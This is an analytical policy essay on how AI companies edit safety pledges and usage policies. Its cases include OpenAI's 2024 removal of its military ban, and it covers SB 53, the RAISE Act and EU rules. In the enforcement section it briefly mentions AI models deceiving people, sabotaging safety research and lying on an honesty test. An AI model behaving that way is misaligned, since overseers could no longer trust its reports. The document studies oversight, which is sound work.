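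People took months to notice the edits at Zoom and Adobe, but once they did, the companies changed the text in less than two weeks. Earlier detection might help more than louder protest. Delay could matter even more for safety pledges, because a developer may release several models in four months, before people learn that a safeguard was weakened and can object.

But the table can include only changes that someone noticed, so averages based on known cases will make detection look faster than it is. The company also made concessions in all three cases, which makes protest look more effective than it may usually be.

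### OpenAI's 2024 edit on military use

In January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with its products, and dropped an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. The rules bind customers, but they also serve as a pledge to everyone else about what OpenAI will allow.

OpenAI's old policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* shows screenshots of both versions, so readers can check the quotations themselves.

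OpenAI made the change on 10 January, and The Intercept reported it two days later. Palazzolo writes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that it had mostly gone unnoticed until then. That was far quicker than in the Zoom and Adobe cases, but early discovery did not lead OpenAI to restore the ban.

The Intercept correctly called the deletion unannounced, but OpenAI did announce the rewrite as a whole. It wrote in its changelog that it had updated the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Gadget Blog's *OpenAI’s policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. Anyone who read that entry would have known that the policy had changed, but would have had no reason to look for a missing ban on military use. A changelog can accurately describe an edit's general purpose and still omit its most important effect.

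OpenAI gave two explanations. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, since ordinary users around the world could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Army Technology quotes the company as saying "It was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old word "military". The second explanation undercuts the first, because it shows that OpenAI also wanted room for work that the old wording might have forbidden.

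The critics were right that the edit made the text more permissive, at least for military work such as logistics and intelligence analysis. The old wording had named a whole field of activity, while the new wording named particular harmful acts. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that this could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, thought the new policy emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law" over safety. The new text was broader in one small respect, since it mentioned using weapons as well as developing them. Felix also said that the military, like anyone else, could not use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property.

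The old text could be read more narrowly, because it banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "military and warfare" as an example. On this reading, an army clerk who used ChatGPT to fill in a form might not have broken the rule. The wording gives some support to OpenAI's remark that the old policy was unclear, although OpenAI could have clarified the policy without deleting the phrase.

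OpenAI's practice probably changed before the edit as well as after it. OpenAI said it was "already working with DARPA", and The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. The previous year, OpenAI had declined to tell the outlet whether it would enforce the ban. After the edit, its military work expanded. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence company, on systems to counter drones. In June 2025 the US Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, whose stated purposes included "warfighting". Both deals would have been hard to reconcile with the old ban. This sequence does not prove that OpenAI made the edit to win these deals, or that its models have hurt anyone.

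OpenAI has since rewritten the policy. The version of 29 October 2025, which OpenAI may have edited again, contains no general ban on military use. It prohibits developing, procuring or using weapons, and it prohibits national security or intelligence uses that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. This wording leaves much of the decision to OpenAI, so an outsider cannot tell from the text which military projects the company would approve.

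Nobody had an obvious legal claim over OpenAI's 2024 edit. Customers lost nothing because the edit loosened a restriction on them, and people whom military use might endanger had no contract with the company.

### When consumer law could apply

The FTC could treat a false safety statement as deceptive only if it was material to consumers. Some safety statements clearly could be, since a parent choosing a chatbot for a child would want to know whether the company had tested how it responds to talk of suicide. A promise to stop development if a model could help build a biological weapon is a harder case, because few people choose a writing assistant on that basis. The FTC could argue that some customers prefer a developer with a reputation for caution, and that a company advertises its safety framework partly to win their business.

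None of the settlements from Gateway to OkCupid concerned a promise about catastrophic risk, so we can only infer how far the FTC's powers extend to such promises. As with privacy promises, a company seems most exposed to FTC action if it breaks a promise that is still on its website. The charge of unfair retroactive change fits poorly, because readers of a safety framework usually don't give the company any data.

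### What the newer AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) can be enforced without showing that a safety promise influenced anyone's purchase. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

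If a company makes "a material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The statute doesn't define "material modification" or "justification". The company does not have to publish the old text beside the new or keep earlier versions online. It may also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. On one reading, a company could apply a weaker rule for 30 days before the public could see it. A regulator might reply that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it.

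SB 53 separately prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Failing to follow their own frameworks is also a violation. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

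New York has copied the 30-day rule almost word for word. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

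The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs from California's law in some ways. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, whereas California asks how the company "approaches" them. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Members of the public cannot sue under the act. A new office in the state's financial regulator may write further rules, including on what companies must publish, so it could presumably require marked-up comparisons.

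The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more exact about edits. Companies that sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires a changelog for "any update" to a company's framework, "describing how and why" the company changed it, with a version number and date. The company must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. At least once a year while its model is on the market, the company must assess the framework and record any failures to follow it.

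| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Applies to companies that signed it |
| Which edits count | Material modifications | Material modifications | Any update |
| What the company must provide | New framework and justification | New framework and justification | New framework and a changelog with reasons, version number and date |
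| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after confirming the update |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office |

The EU's rule would give a checker better material than California's, but the measures on updates and notification do not require the company to publish the changelog. In California, the public receives the new text and a reason but must find the old text itself. Combining the two approaches in a public changelog, with the full wording of each edit, would be better than either. Outsiders could then check the company's description of an edit against the wording, which they could not do from OpenAI's 2024 entry alone.

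Illinois has also passed a law on the most powerful models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. These state laws may not last in their present form. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

Even now, the rule on modified frameworks in California's SB 53 would probably not cover an edit like OpenAI's in 2024. A usage policy is not normally part of a company's framework for catastrophic risk, and the law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from such risk. But companies must list general restrictions on a model's use when they release it, so readers could compare the lists from one release to the next.

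### Enforcement in 2026

The first public test of SB 53 was a dispute over what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" risk for cybersecurity under the framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this.

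OpenAI had set out this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model, not in the framework. If critics are right that the framework was clear, the safety report in effect changed the rule without changing the framework's text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI held that it had clarified what the rule always meant. Either way, a tracker that followed only the framework would have recorded no edit.

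California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September 2026 the Midas Project made another allegation about OpenAI's Astra models. It said the company had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither allegation appears to have led to a public enforcement action by early December. Both concern whether OpenAI followed its commitments, so the 30-day rule on changed frameworks remains untested.

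*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check them. It calls the law a first step and says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. It also says that how detailed a framework must be is one of the questions the state has to settle early. The level of detail matters for edits too, because nobody can tell whether a change is material if the original commitment was too vague to test. California's Attorney General has since joined a state senator in proposing stronger rules, according to the CBS News report *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

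### Who watches developers' pages

The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a public dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of alleged breaches. It has also tracked how companies carry out their Seoul commitments. Its best-known findings are more often about companies departing from a published text than about silent edits.

At Google, the issue was whether a new product needed new tests. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, the company released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with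 its own safety document. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which the timing makes plausible but does not prove.

Outsiders could check the xAI case more easily because the company had published a specific threshold. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed the conflict, because xAI had not changed the text.

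Commercial trackers cover more pages in less depth. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* follows 59 AI platforms, including their safety frameworks. In June 2026 ConductAtlas recorded that OpenAI had removed three sentences about feedback and testing from its safety page, and rated the change low severity because the stated commitments had not materially changed. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI reorganised the page again in August and replaced a featured item about its April 2025 Preparedness Framework with newer material. Removing a featured item does not withdraw the framework, though a reader who saw only "removed" in an alert might think so.

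Some important changes appear in documents that few people would think to track. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed while reading OpenAI's tax filing that its mission, previously to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", no longer included the word "safely". The filing covered 2024 and came out in November 2025, Ebrahim writes in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) places the deletion in a longer series of edits. A mission statement is too general to show that OpenAI dropped any particular safeguard. But the tax filings gave Ebrahim a dated record that the company could not quietly replace, as it could a page on its own website.

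Broader reviews can show a trend that no single edit reveals. Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

All these watchers work mainly from public material, so they can establish what a page said and when a model came out, but usually not which tests a company ran or what its managers decided. SB 53 may help, because it protects employees who manage serious safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Watchdog groups also have their own aims. The Midas Project wants stricter rules for AI companies, which is a reason to check its interpretations against the original documents, though not to dismiss them.

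### Could criticism of edits discourage specific pledges?

If critics treat every edit as a betrayal, companies may respond with vaguer wording, as Zoom and WeTransfer did. xAI's 50% limit, for example, exposed the company to criticism it would have avoided by promising to "take honesty seriously" instead.

Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding precautions. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and version 3.0 of that policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

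That change was public. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, explained that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But his explanation points to a problem with strict pledges. If a test result would force a company to stop work while its competitors continued, the people interpreting the result have a reason to find the model safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also cited competitors who were "blazing ahead".

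One reply is that critics can object to secrecy and false statements without objecting to every change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that under SB 53 a company adopts a plan of its choice and is honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". This answers the worry about edits fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the worry about thin compliance documents, because a company can be penalised for breaking a binding promise even if it never edits the promise.

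Gallagher proposes minimum standards, so that a company cannot avoid scrutiny by promising almost nothing. AI could have something similar to the US system for accounting, in which an expert body supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules that public companies must follow. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Both may be right, because officials who might write a poor technical test themselves could still require a company to state its own test clearly enough for someone else to apply it.

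Watchers can also reduce the problem by recording which pledges companies have not made. A scoreboard that counts only broken promises gives the best score to a company that made no promises. If it also showed which developers had set a numerical limit, those developers would get some credit for being specific, even if they later raised the limit and explained why.

These cases suggest that the objection is stronger against large penalties for breaking a pledge than against a duty to disclose edits. A developer can publish the old and new wording side by side with very little effort, and doing so does not prevent a justified change. A disclosure duty would still slightly favour vague pledges, because a company with a vague framework can change its practice without editing the text.
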